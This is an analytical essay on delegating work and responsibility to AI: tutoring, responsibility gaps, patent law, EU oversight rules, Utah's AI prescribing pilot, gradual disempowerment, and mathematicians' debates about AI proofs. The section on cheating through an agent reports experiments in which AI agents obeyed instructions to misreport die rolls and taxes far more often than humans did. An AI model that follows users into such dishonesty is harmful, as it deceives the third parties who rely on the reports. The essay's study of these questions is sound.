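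AI can also speed up learning. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with an AI tutor and another in class, in random order. The students learned more from the tutor, in less time. The researchers had designed it to guide students one step at a time instead of giving them the solution. Professional Go players also improved after programs surpassed them. These results fit Shen and Tamkin's if AI helps people learn when it explains things and hinders them when it does the work for them. However, the tutoring trial tested students right after single lessons, on physics that teachers already knew.

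*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) is an interview study of junior software developers. One participant describes AI as "a tutor that's there for you", but most say they learn less deeply with it. In 12 of the 13 interviews, juniors no longer ask senior colleagues how to write a piece of code. They still ask about business rules and the overall design of a system, so they may keep some of the contact that teaches judgement but lose much of the practice.

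Catalini and colleagues hope that AI-generated simulations can replace that practice, but they say that if people can simulate a task perfectly, an AI can learn it from the same simulation, so simulators alone can't keep people ahead of machines. People can still be useful checkers without being ahead. A doctor who finds fewer growths than the AI still helps if she finds some that the AI missed. To test whether training produces such checkers, a trial would have to count the AI's mistakes that people catch. Neither the programming quiz nor the physics test did this.

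## How far responsibility can be handed to an AI

A power company that lets an AI agent invent its batteries might say the agent is responsible for them. This could mean that the agent does the design work, decides which design to build, sets the goal the design has to meet, pays for the damage if a battery catches fire, or takes the blame for the fire. A general AI could take over some of these roles more easily than others.

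| What people hand over | Could a general AI take it over? | On what condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Yes, if the work is intellectual | It has the tools and information it needs |
| Making the decision | Yes | The people in charge let it, and the law allows this |
| Setting the goal | In part | People have settled whose interests count, or accept the AI's answer |
| Paying for harm | Only with money that someone provides | The law lets it hold money, or its owner insures it |
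| Bearing blame | Not today, and perhaps never | It understands what it did wrong and can answer for it |

People let an AI decide part of the goal whenever they give it a vague instruction. If a company asks an AI agent for a cheap battery, the agent has to work out whether that means cheap to buy or cheap to own for 20 years. But when customers and shareholders want different things, the agent's answer settles the disagreement only if both groups accept it.

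Lawmakers could let an AI hold money, as they let companies do. Suppose the power company gave its agent $1 million to cover damages, and a fire then caused $5 million of damage. If nobody else was liable, the victims would go without the other $4 million, so the arrangement would mainly protect the company.

Blame is the hardest part of responsibility to hand to an AI. When people blame a colleague, they usually expect an explanation, regret and better behaviour. A company can retrain an AI agent or switch it off, but that is more like recalling a product than blaming a colleague. A general AI could explain its mistake and apologise convincingly, but people would still disagree about whether it felt regret.

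### The responsibility gap

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that people may fail to correct a machine in time even if it is no more intelligent than they are, because it can finish a task long before anyone understands how it did so. In one of his examples, a factory owner programs a plant to make as many bottles as possible. He can switch it off at any time, but he goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

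Matthias concluded in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that if a machine learns from experience, its maker and operator can't predict what it will do, so nobody can fairly hold them responsible for what it does. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

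Suppose the agent adds a chemical to the battery that no chemist would have considered. The battery passes every test and then catches fire in its third summer. The company's chemists didn't choose the chemical, the AI's developers know nothing about batteries, and the manager followed the approved procedure.

One reply is that people can be responsible for a harm without having predicted it. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't know which child it will bite, but is still to blame for the bite. The power company knew that its agent's designs could fail in unexpected ways, so it may be to blame for selling them after too little testing. On this view, there is no gap in responsibility where someone took an unreasonable risk.

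If the company tested the battery as thoroughly as anyone could, perhaps nobody is to blame, but the same is true when a careful human chemist's design fails. But the chemist can explain her reasoning afterwards. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that people expect such an explanation when something goes wrong, and that complex systems make it harder to give. So part of the gap remains even where nobody deserves blame, because no person may be able to explain why the battery contained that chemical.

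Another reply is to fill the gap by agreement. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does. A director of the power company could do the same for its batteries. The victims would then know who has to answer to them, and the director would have a strong reason to insist on good tests. But her promise can't make her guilty of a mistake that nobody could have foreseen, and a company could pay someone to accept the responsibility.

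Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure and so protect the system and its makers. Elish's cases include Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that height had a few minutes to work out what was happening. They made serious errors, but the automation had also left them badly prepared. A company that makes a person responsible for an AI therefore has to give that person enough time, information and power to change what the AI does.

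### Cheating through an agent

Delegation can also change what people ask for. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the first main study, 597 participants each saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, while reporting only sixes would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a program do it.

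| How participants reported their rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the program what to report for each possible roll | 75% |
| They chose a set of examples for the program to learn from | 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

Turning a dial towards profit probably makes cheating more comfortable because the person never has to tell the machine to lie. A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty varied with the type of instruction almost as it had in the first study. The dial may exaggerate the difference, since any setting short of full accuracy counts as some cheating, but the main findings also hold when the comparison uses the reported numbers instead.

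To test whether people ask machines to cheat more than they ask other people, Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI agent. Participants asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, with no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more. In a similar experiment on tax, participants wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and people to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. The danger of delegating to AI therefore seems to come mainly from vague instructions, which machines make easy to give.

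Human and AI agents differed much more. When told to cheat fully, human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. AI agents obeyed about 60% of the time in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced the AI agents' cheating more than any other warning did, but someone would have to write a new ban for every kind of task.

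The AI agents were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are old, so the rates at which they obeyed are a poor guide to current systems. The evidence about people is less likely to be out of date, although the stakes were only a few cents. An executive who tells an agent to get a battery certified as cheaply as possible has not asked it to hide a failed test. A human chemist might refuse to hide one, so a company that replaces its chemists with agents would need agents that also refuse.

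### Who counts as the inventor or author

American patent law requires a human inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents that named an AI system as the inventor, but in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) a federal appeals court ruled that an inventor must be a natural person. The patent office's current guidance, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment, even when they generate ideas. The human inventor must have conceived the invention, which means having a specific solution in mind, "not just a general goal or research plan".

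If the power company asks for a cheap battery and the agent supplies the whole chemistry, the company contributed only a goal. No person conceived the battery, so nobody can validly patent it. A chemist who thought of the electrolyte and used the agent only to help make the battery would have a much better claim to a patent. The patent office normally presumes that the people named on an application are the inventors, so the question of who conceived the battery is most likely to come up when a competitor challenges the patent in court.

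The guidance doesn't bind the courts, according to an alert by the law firm Nixon Peabody, reported in yam News's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰* (2026). A patent consists of numbered claims, and an earlier ruling suggests that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate them all. The firm therefore advises companies to record exactly what each person contributed and to consider keeping some inventions secret instead of patenting them. The law gives companies an incentive to involve a person even if the AI could invent without one, and to exaggerate what that person did. Legislators could remove both incentives by changing the definition of an inventor.

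Thaler also sought copyright for a picture that he says an AI made on its own. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The Court gave no reasons, and its refusal leaves the ruling against Thaler in place without endorsing it. Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, says the refusal ends the matter, at least for now.

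Mathematicians are still arguing about authorship. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that the Leiden Declaration reserves credit for humans, while OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author. The mathematician Po-Shen Loh reports in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (2026) that the declaration had more than 4,000 signatories by mid-September. Anthropic's paper on the zeros of the zeta function credits Claude with the work, while Furman and Alpöge took responsibility for communicating it.

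Terence Tao has suggested the stricter rule that people should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. This would ensure that somebody can answer for every published proof. It would also have delayed publication of Claude and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean accepted in November 2026 before any expert could explain it properly.

### Oversight and compensation in Europe

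The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in hiring, policing and the electricity supply. The overseers must be able to interpret a system's output, overrule it and stop the system. This requirement would cover an AI that keeps the electricity grid safe, but probably not an agent that only designs batteries. It isn't in force yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation postponed it by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing its content.

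An EU code of practice asks developers of the most capable general-purpose models to state who is responsible for managing the largest risks. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), they have to assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. They must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. This requirement is directly relevant to Elish's worry, because an overseer without resources can be blamed for failures but can do little to prevent them.

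Compensation depends much less on finding someone to blame. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring a new product liability directive into national law. Under it, a family injured by a burning battery would have to show that the battery was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it did nothing wrong, but not for money that the agent loses. JPMorgan, for example, makes the client bear any losses its agent causes.

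Matthias wrote that makers could be neither morally responsible nor liable for what learning machines do. He was too pessimistic about liability, since European rules dating from 1985 already made producers pay for defective products without proof of fault (European Commission's *Liability for defective products*). But in many countries a producer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Matthias had this kind of case in mind, so an AI that invents things no expert understands could make this defence more common.

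The European Commission also proposed a separate law on AI liability, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including how to divide responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a system. Recent incidents have also raised the question of who is responsible when an agent does harm during testing, before it is sold. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament's centrist groups disagreed in October 2026 about whether to bring liability rules back.

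### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is handing one kind of medical decision to an AI in stages. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions after the AI has made them. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

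For the first 100 patients, the AI does the task and a doctor makes the decision. From the 101st patient on, the AI also makes the decision, and the doctor can only correct it afterwards. The AI doesn't set the goal at any stage.

The AI can also choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. This rules out isotretinoin capsules, an effective acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The list may protect patients more than the reviews do, because a patient who gets a rash from the wrong cream can usually stop using it.

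If doctors find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, they can be 95% confident that the AI makes one in fewer than about 3% of cases. With no serious errors among 500 patients, the limit falls to about 0.6%. That could still mean 6,000 serious errors in a million prescriptions, which might be acceptable if the errors caused rashes but not if they caused birth defects. A schedule long enough for creams would therefore be too short for isotretinoin. These figures assume that later patients resemble the early ones.

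The doctors may become less careful as the AI builds a good record. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only give advice gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, so a safety check made at launch can become outdated. A doctor who has approved 99 good prescriptions may hardly read the hundredth. Utah could test this by slipping a few deliberately wrong prescriptions into the queue and counting how many the doctors catch.

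In the last stage, a doctor who checks a weekly sample of prescriptions can't prevent a harmful one outside it. Blaming her for it would make her a moral crumple zone, a person held responsible for a system's failure despite having little control over it. The company, or whoever set the sample size, would be more responsible.

### The case for letting machines decide

If an AI makes better decisions than people, keeping people in charge can make the results worse. Suppose an AI gets 20 of every 1,000 prescriptions wrong. A doctor who has to approve each one catches 10 of these mistakes, but also wrongly changes 20 of the 980 correct prescriptions. Patients then receive 30 wrong prescriptions instead of 20. If the doctor wrongly changed only five, the total would be 15, and her review would help. Whether a human veto helps therefore depends on how well the person can tell the AI's mistakes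 from its correct decisions. In the combined experiments on people and AI, people often added nothing where the AI was stronger.

Human decisions can come too late. When a fault occurs on a power line, protective equipment disconnects the line within a fraction of a second, without an engineer's approval. Engineers still have authority over the equipment because they decided in advance what should trigger it and can change the settings. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues more generally that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling the AI systems. They can do this only if someone notices when the outcomes go wrong and is able to change them.

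Some people also suspect experts of defending their own position. Loh quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who described the mathematicians' protests against AI companies as "a loss of control from incumbents in a scientific field". Professions do sometimes keep out competitors who would serve the public better. But a self-interested expert can still be right about a danger, so Gans's point is a reason to examine the experts' arguments more closely rather than dismiss them.

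### An expert at every control point

Loh replies that each profession should publicly commit to helping humanity flourish and be willing to change to do so. He argues that people must stay in charge in every field, because no species has ever handed control to a less capable one. Older software followed instructions that people wrote, but nobody can directly read the reasoning of an advanced AI system, and some of these systems have already hacked others. Loh therefore wants an expert in charge at every control point, from banking to drinking water.

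The argument about species is weak because no species has ever designed another to serve it, so the past contains no close precedent. The argument from unpredictability is stronger. If nobody can predict how a system will behave, it makes sense to have someone nearby who can tell whether the water is clean or the bank is sound, and who can intervene. A public commitment is less reassuring, because a profession that only wanted to protect its jobs would make the same one.

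Loh expects that this would create far more skilled jobs than people could fill. AI companies would then have to either slow down to match the supply of experts or wait until disasters forced them to. But someone has to pay these experts, and a company that bears little of the damage from a disaster has little reason to. His forecast therefore depends on governments requiring human control and on schools and employers training enough people to exercise it.

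If there are too few experts, it also matters which decisions they oversee. The power company might let agents choose the colour of a battery's casing and the timing of its tests, but keep a chemist in charge of releasing new designs to households. A bad design may already be in 50,000 homes when the first battery catches fire, whereas a bad test only wastes a week. Assigning experts to the decisions that are hardest to reverse would keep much of the protection Loh wants with far fewer people. Someone would still have to judge which decisions those are, and the AI might be better at that too.

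### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose authority even if every AI system did what its user asked. Good's condition that the machine be docile would therefore not be enough to prevent this.

People influence the economy and the state partly through choices such as voting and shopping, and partly because governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, pay for work is about 60% of national output and consumer spending about 70%. If machines did most of the work, governments and companies could lose much less by ignoring people's wishes. For example, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and replacing them with obedient machines would remove that check. The human agents who refused to cheat in Köbis's experiments provided a similar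 check.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, competition pushes companies and countries to hand decisions to AI. A company that checks every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide, and a country that keeps people in charge of its economy or army may fall behind its rivals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI. More productive teams could win even if their work reflects human values less well.

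The usual remedies may shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of a job, and the government no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which have less reason to listen to their citizens. They expect laws that require human oversight to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit companies lose by complying, the more they will try to evade the laws.

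The comparison with oil states shows that the mechanism is real, but not that its result is inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions built before the money arrives can apparently survive it. But Norway still needs human workers and soldiers, so it can't show what would happen to a state that needs neither.

The claim about competition also has exceptions. Airlines have followed expensive safety rules for decades because their competitors must follow them too and because crashes are bad for business. Oversight puts a company at a disadvantage only if it costs more than the mistakes it prevents, and stricter liability would make those mistakes more expensive. Rivalry between countries is harder to address because no government can impose rules on all of them.

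*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios in which people gradually lose power assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is doubtful if AI is also disrupting the economy and the state, because building chips and data centres requires both to work well. Disruption could therefore slow AI progress and give people time to respond, though a society in crisis may not respond wisely.

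### Taking authority back

People often delegate decisions without losing authority, because they can change the instructions or dismiss whoever carries them out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore calls a loss of influence permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of restoring it. It adds that people can keep formal authority after they have lost real influence.

Suppose a power company lets an AI run the electricity grid under a contract that allows the company to switch it off at any time. In the first year this is easy, because the former operators still work in the building. Ten years later they have retired, and the grid has thousands of small batteries that no human team could coordinate. The company still has the legal right to switch the AI off, but doing so would cause a blackout, so the handover has become effectively permanent without anyone deciding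 that it should.

People have so far taken back some of the authority they gave to AI. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models, and its researchers switched to other models within days. The switch was easy because substitutes were available. It would be much harder for a hospital or an electricity grid that depended on a single system.

The power company could keep real authority over the grid by having people run part of it without the AI for a few days each year. If they couldn't, the company would find out during a planned exercise instead of an emergency. It could also keep an older, simpler control system working and avoid connecting anything to the grid that only the AI can manage. These precautions would also help with Wiener's problem, because people who regularly run the grid are more likely to notice when the AI is running it badly.

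However, keeping twenty standby operators at $100,000 each would cost the company $2 million a year, and a competitor without them could use that saving to lower its prices. Customers would see no difference in service until the AI failed. A regulator can remove the competitor's advantage by requiring every company to keep such a reserve, as many regulators already do with spare generating capacity. But it has to act while there are still experienced operators to employ, and before the companies that have dismissed theirs become powerful enough to block the rule.

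## Arguments about understanding, choice of goals and purpose

Standby operators keep their jobs in case the AI fails. If it never failed, and could solve every problem anyone had posed, people might wonder what was left for them to do. Mathematicians have had to face this question early. After OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it", according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). That leaves open whether he might prove theorems for other reasons.

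### Understanding

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map without giving neighbouring countries the same colour. The proof caused controversy. Thurston (1994), one of the leading geometers of his time, thought in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was right. He thought it arose because mathematicians also wanted to understand why the theorem was true. He compared them to people who print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find that a list of answers isn't what they wanted. He concluded that what mathematicians produce is human understanding.

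Thurston's best evidence is what happened when he proved theorems too quickly as a young man working on foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it because he was "cleaning it out". Plenty of interesting questions remained, and he thought people could probably have answered them. But his papers were hard to learn from, and newcomers saw little chance of understanding the subject for themselves or getting credit for a theorem.

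When Thurston moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he did the reverse. He sent notes explaining his ways of thinking to about 1,200 people and did not rush to publish all the theorems he could prove. Others found their own proofs, and the subject flourished. These are only two cases, and both come from his own account, but they suggest that supplying answers can drive people out of a field where work remains, and AI systems now supply answers much faster than he did.

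On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's announcement, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Famous problems were good targets because solving them required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. A machine can now solve such a problem without anybody learning the ideas. The medallists accept that AI could also speed up real understanding, but they fear that mass-produced answers will destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

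*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) illustrates the worry with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that two cubes of positive whole numbers never add up to another cube, and likewise for all higher powers. If a machine had produced a valid but incomprehensible proof in 1990, a few years before Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover everything that made Wiles's proof important. The Riemann hypothesis is now in roughly the same position as Fermat's Last Theorem was in 1990.

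However, many mathematicians don't put understanding first. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from people who solve problems in order to understand to people who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He has some sympathy with the second group and objects to telling them that their temperament is wrong. Thurston met a similar objection from Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn. He wrote his essay partly to defend his own work against them, which people often forget, according to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026). In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn warned that a mathematician as powerful as Thurston should be careful about assuming that others need what he needs. Thurston himself noticed that people sometimes want a theorem only so that they can rely on it. A machine that solves every problem would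 leave very little to do for people who mainly want problems solved.

The economist Joshua Gans thinks the medallists have no good reason to complain, even on their own terms. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, Gans (2026) points out that mathematicians offered a prize for solving Navier–Stokes when they could have paid people to work on it. The problem is so old that searching for a solution should already have taught them whatever it could. When Grigori Perelman solved another of the prize problems, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2002, mathematicians wrote no letter of protest and awarded him a Fields Medal.

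But the search was still producing ideas. The method OpenAI's agents relied on was only a few years old. Perelman's case is different too, because he proved the Poincaré conjecture by proving Thurston's broader conjecture about three-dimensional spaces. His proof reached people who had spent two decades learning the subject, some of them from Thurston's notes. Mathematicians can absorb one such proof over several years, but we can't infer from that how they would cope with hundreds in a day.

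Gans makes a better point when he says that people can keep working on a problem after someone has solved it. Sussman (2026) makes a related point in *Only Anatevka*, discussing a petition which warned that mathematicians "may be forced to abruptly abort" their projects when an AI solves the problem first. Sussman asks who would be forcing them, and blames a mismatch between the values mathematicians profess and the incentives they have set up.

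An experience from Gowers's childhood supports this. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), which go up by 6 each time. He never found a proof, but when he later learned about such sequences at school, he understood them much better for having found the pattern himself. Leonhard Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but Gowers didn't know that. If a machine had been available to tell him, he might have spent fewer happy hours on the problem.

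Mathematicians who value understanding could reward it. Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, says nothing stops them from paying and promoting people who make sense of what an AI has already proved. He expects the outcome to depend more on how well mathematicians adapt than on what the AI companies decide. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit that a proof of an open problem used to earn.

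Cowen also suggests that people might use AI to produce and teach mathematical understanding. This is the most serious objection to the medallists, and it also counts against Cowen's first suggestion, because a university that can get excellent explanations from AI has less reason to promote people for writing them. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), M. Levent Doğan asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and at nothing else. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) says that people who hope AI is inherently unable to write exposition or build theories will be disappointed. Buckmaster and Alpöge spent weeks making one AI-written proof readable, but that difficulty reflects the models of 2026 and may not persist.

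Thurston half-seriously defined mathematicians as "those humans who advance human understanding of mathematics". Taken literally, this definition excludes all machines, but a machine whose explanation enabled thousands of people to understand a proof would also have advanced human understanding.

The machine still couldn't understand things on people's behalf, any more than a coach can get fit for an athlete. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) thinks that human understanding can deepen even as producing mathematics depends on it less, but only if universities change what they reward. The need to understand things for themselves gives people good reason to study, and even to rediscover things as Gowers did, but much less reason to look for results that nobody has found.

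### Choosing what matters

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen to it. Most true theorems have no direct practical use, so he argues that their importance comes from the value people assign to them. While proofs were hard to find, mathematicians could mostly judge a result by whether it served an established goal or solved a notorious problem. Once machines can supply proofs on demand, difficulty is a poor guide to value, and somebody has to decide openly which questions are worth asking.

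One could take this to mean that AI can't think of good questions, an empirical claim that the next model may refute. Schneier and Rafi defended a version of that claim in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026). They sorted AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. In May, for instance, an OpenAI model had used ideas from algebraic number theory to disprove the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Schneier and Rafi think an expert in algebraic number theory who looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but no such expert had a reason to try.

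Schneier and Rafi had not yet seen an AI build a substantial new theory, and they judged the models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". Less than three months later, Claude and Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so that comparison is badly out of date. It will be hard to say whether the proof contains a new theory until somebody can explain it. Schneier and Rafi were confident that AI would acquire the creativity to build new theories, and guessed that this would happen "sooner rather than later". Models still often disagreed with experts about which of two research proposals was better, but nothing suggests that they always will.

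Braverman argues that mathematicians are not in a contest to stay ahead of AI, "even when it comes to proposing good questions", because a machine can't decide what matters to people. The power company's agent might correctly predict that the town, after a year of thought, would prefer a quiet battery to a cheap one. Even if it predicted this better than the townspeople could, it would only be predicting their preference, and they could reject the quiet battery without being wrong about how batteries work. Better AI wouldn't change this, because people's goals are theirs to set.

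Choosing goals would preserve little of people's role in invention. If that were all that remained, they would be customers rather than inventors. Braverman compares mathematicians to appraisers who mark down gold when someone discovers how to make it cheaply. But an appraiser only estimates what buyers will pay, and a machine could do that. The buyers' wishes set the price, and they can want a ring without knowing any metallurgy. Similarly, a patient who wants to be cured sets a goal for medical research without being able to do any.

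Braverman tries to close this gap by arguing that a community can judge value credibly only when many of its members do the work themselves. This is plausible up to a point, since a person who has never struggled with a proof may have little idea what she is choosing between and may accept whatever the machine recommends. But film critics judge films without directing any. Judging mathematics well probably requires some experience of doing it, but that experience could come from old problems as well as new ones. His claim is also empirical, unlike the claim about whose ends count.

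The phrase "every posed problem" leaves open where problems come from. In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, Kasirzadeh (2026) contrasts two models of progress. In the "checklist" model, mathematics advances when someone solves a problem on a list that people drew up fairly recently, so a machine that solved every problem on the list would finish the subject. In the "generative encounter" model, mathematics is open-ended, and people's purposes, desires and experience help determine its direction, so new problems would keep appearing on any list.

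Kasirzadeh's second model fits the history better, because few of today's problems would have made sense to a mathematician in 1700. It also explains why solving everything on the list wouldn't end mathematics. But it doesn't guarantee that people will be the ones who add new problems, and Kasirzadeh says only that human purposes shape the subject "for the time being". People are unsettled about this. Among the reactions Kasirzadeh collects, Terence Tao expects mathematicians to emerge stronger, while the philosopher Logan Graves thinks they will live like priests and then monks rather than as researchers.

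### Purpose

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits considered activities that serve nobody, and defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole. She could carry it there, but she accepts rules that forbid this because without them there would be no golf. For Suits, a game needs a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, rules that exclude the easiest ways of reaching it, and players who accept the rules for the sake of the activity.

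Suits then imagined a Utopia where machines provide everything. One inhabitant gets bored and wants to build houses, although houses appear on request. Another wants to do science, although all the answers are already on file. Suits concluded that both would be playing games, because each refuses an easier way of getting the result. By his definition, a chemist who chooses to design a battery by hand when an AI agent could produce a better one in minutes is also playing a game.

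The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that games could fill a life worth living, but his book *The Grasshopper* ends with a doubt. He pictures people in Utopia who can't bear the idea of only playing. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again, and in the end they ban the computers. People who argue that AI will always need human inventors may be right, but the story is a useful warning that the wish to be needed is a strong motive for believing it.

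The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Deep Utopia* (2024) that technology could make effort unnecessary outside paid work too. This includes exercising, learning languages and bringing up children, which people who expect to lose their jobs often imagine doing with their time. If a pill makes people fit, they no longer have to run for their health, and a perfect robot nanny would take away one reason for looking after one's own child. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines take over only paid work.

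Bostrom still finds several things that could make such a life good. People can still have pleasure and rich experiences, and do things they enjoy for their own sake. They can also adopt artificial purposes, which are goals they define so that only their own efforts can achieve them. Other people can supply such purposes too. If a violin maker wants her grandson to carry on her craft, only he can grant that wish, even if robots make beautiful violins and she may not need any more of them.

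John Danaher and Sven Nyholm are more worried about work. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), they describe a counterpart to the responsibility gap for good outcomes. When a machine does the important part of a job, no person deserves much credit for the result. In their view, the size of an achievement depends on how valuable the result is, how much the person contributed, what effort or sacrifice it took and whether the person acted voluntarily. By these criteria, a manager who types "design a cheap battery" and gets an excellent one has achieved almost nothing.

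The chemist who designs her own battery for the love of it does well on effort, contribution and free choice, but badly on the value of the result, because nobody will use it. Her work may still be worthwhile. People admire climbers who reach a summit on foot, even though a helicopter could have taken them and nobody needed them to be there. Gowers gives a real example from research. His group in Cambridge tried to work out how people find proofs so that computers could do the same, and language models then learned to prove theorems without the group's help. This removed one of the group's main motives, but he still considers the work interesting and valuable.

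A person can climb a mountain that others have already climbed, but someone who designs a battery that already exists has only reinvented it. Inventors could choose designs that no machine has tried, but being first would mean little if a machine could have produced the same design in a second.

Much of the worth of past inventions also came from people's need for them. Suppose a machine had produced a polio vaccine the year before Jonas Salk did. His work would have taken the same skill and persistence, and he might have enjoyed it just as much, but no child would have escaped paralysis because of it. Invention for its own sake would therefore lose the part of its worth that comes from meeting a need. That part is nearly all of a vaccine's worth, but it may be quite small for a theorem in pure mathematics. Even so, mathematicians would feel the loss. Thurston wrote of the joy of mathematics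 but denied that anyone does it solely for its own sake, since mathematicians want to be appreciated and like to help one another.

Restrepo's title, *We Won't be Missed*, refers to people's contribution to the economy. In his model, once machines do nearly all the work, output would hardly fall if everyone stopped working, and growth would continue as before.

This remark is about humanity as a whole, and few people have ever drawn their sense of purpose from national output. If one chemist retires today, the growth figures don't change either. Her work more often has a point because particular customers and colleagues rely on it. In Restrepo's model, she could lose this too, because a machine could replace her at the same cost. But that doesn't mean nobody would miss her. The violin maker would miss her grandson, and a student might miss a teacher who had been replaced by a better one.

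### Having a reason and being needed

Each argument can be tested by asking whether anyone besides the inventors would be worse off if they stopped inventing. The argument from purpose mostly fails this test. People can have good reason to keep inventing, as they have reason to play chess, but usually only the inventor would lose by stopping. The exception is someone like the grandson, whose effort the violin maker needs regardless of what he produces.

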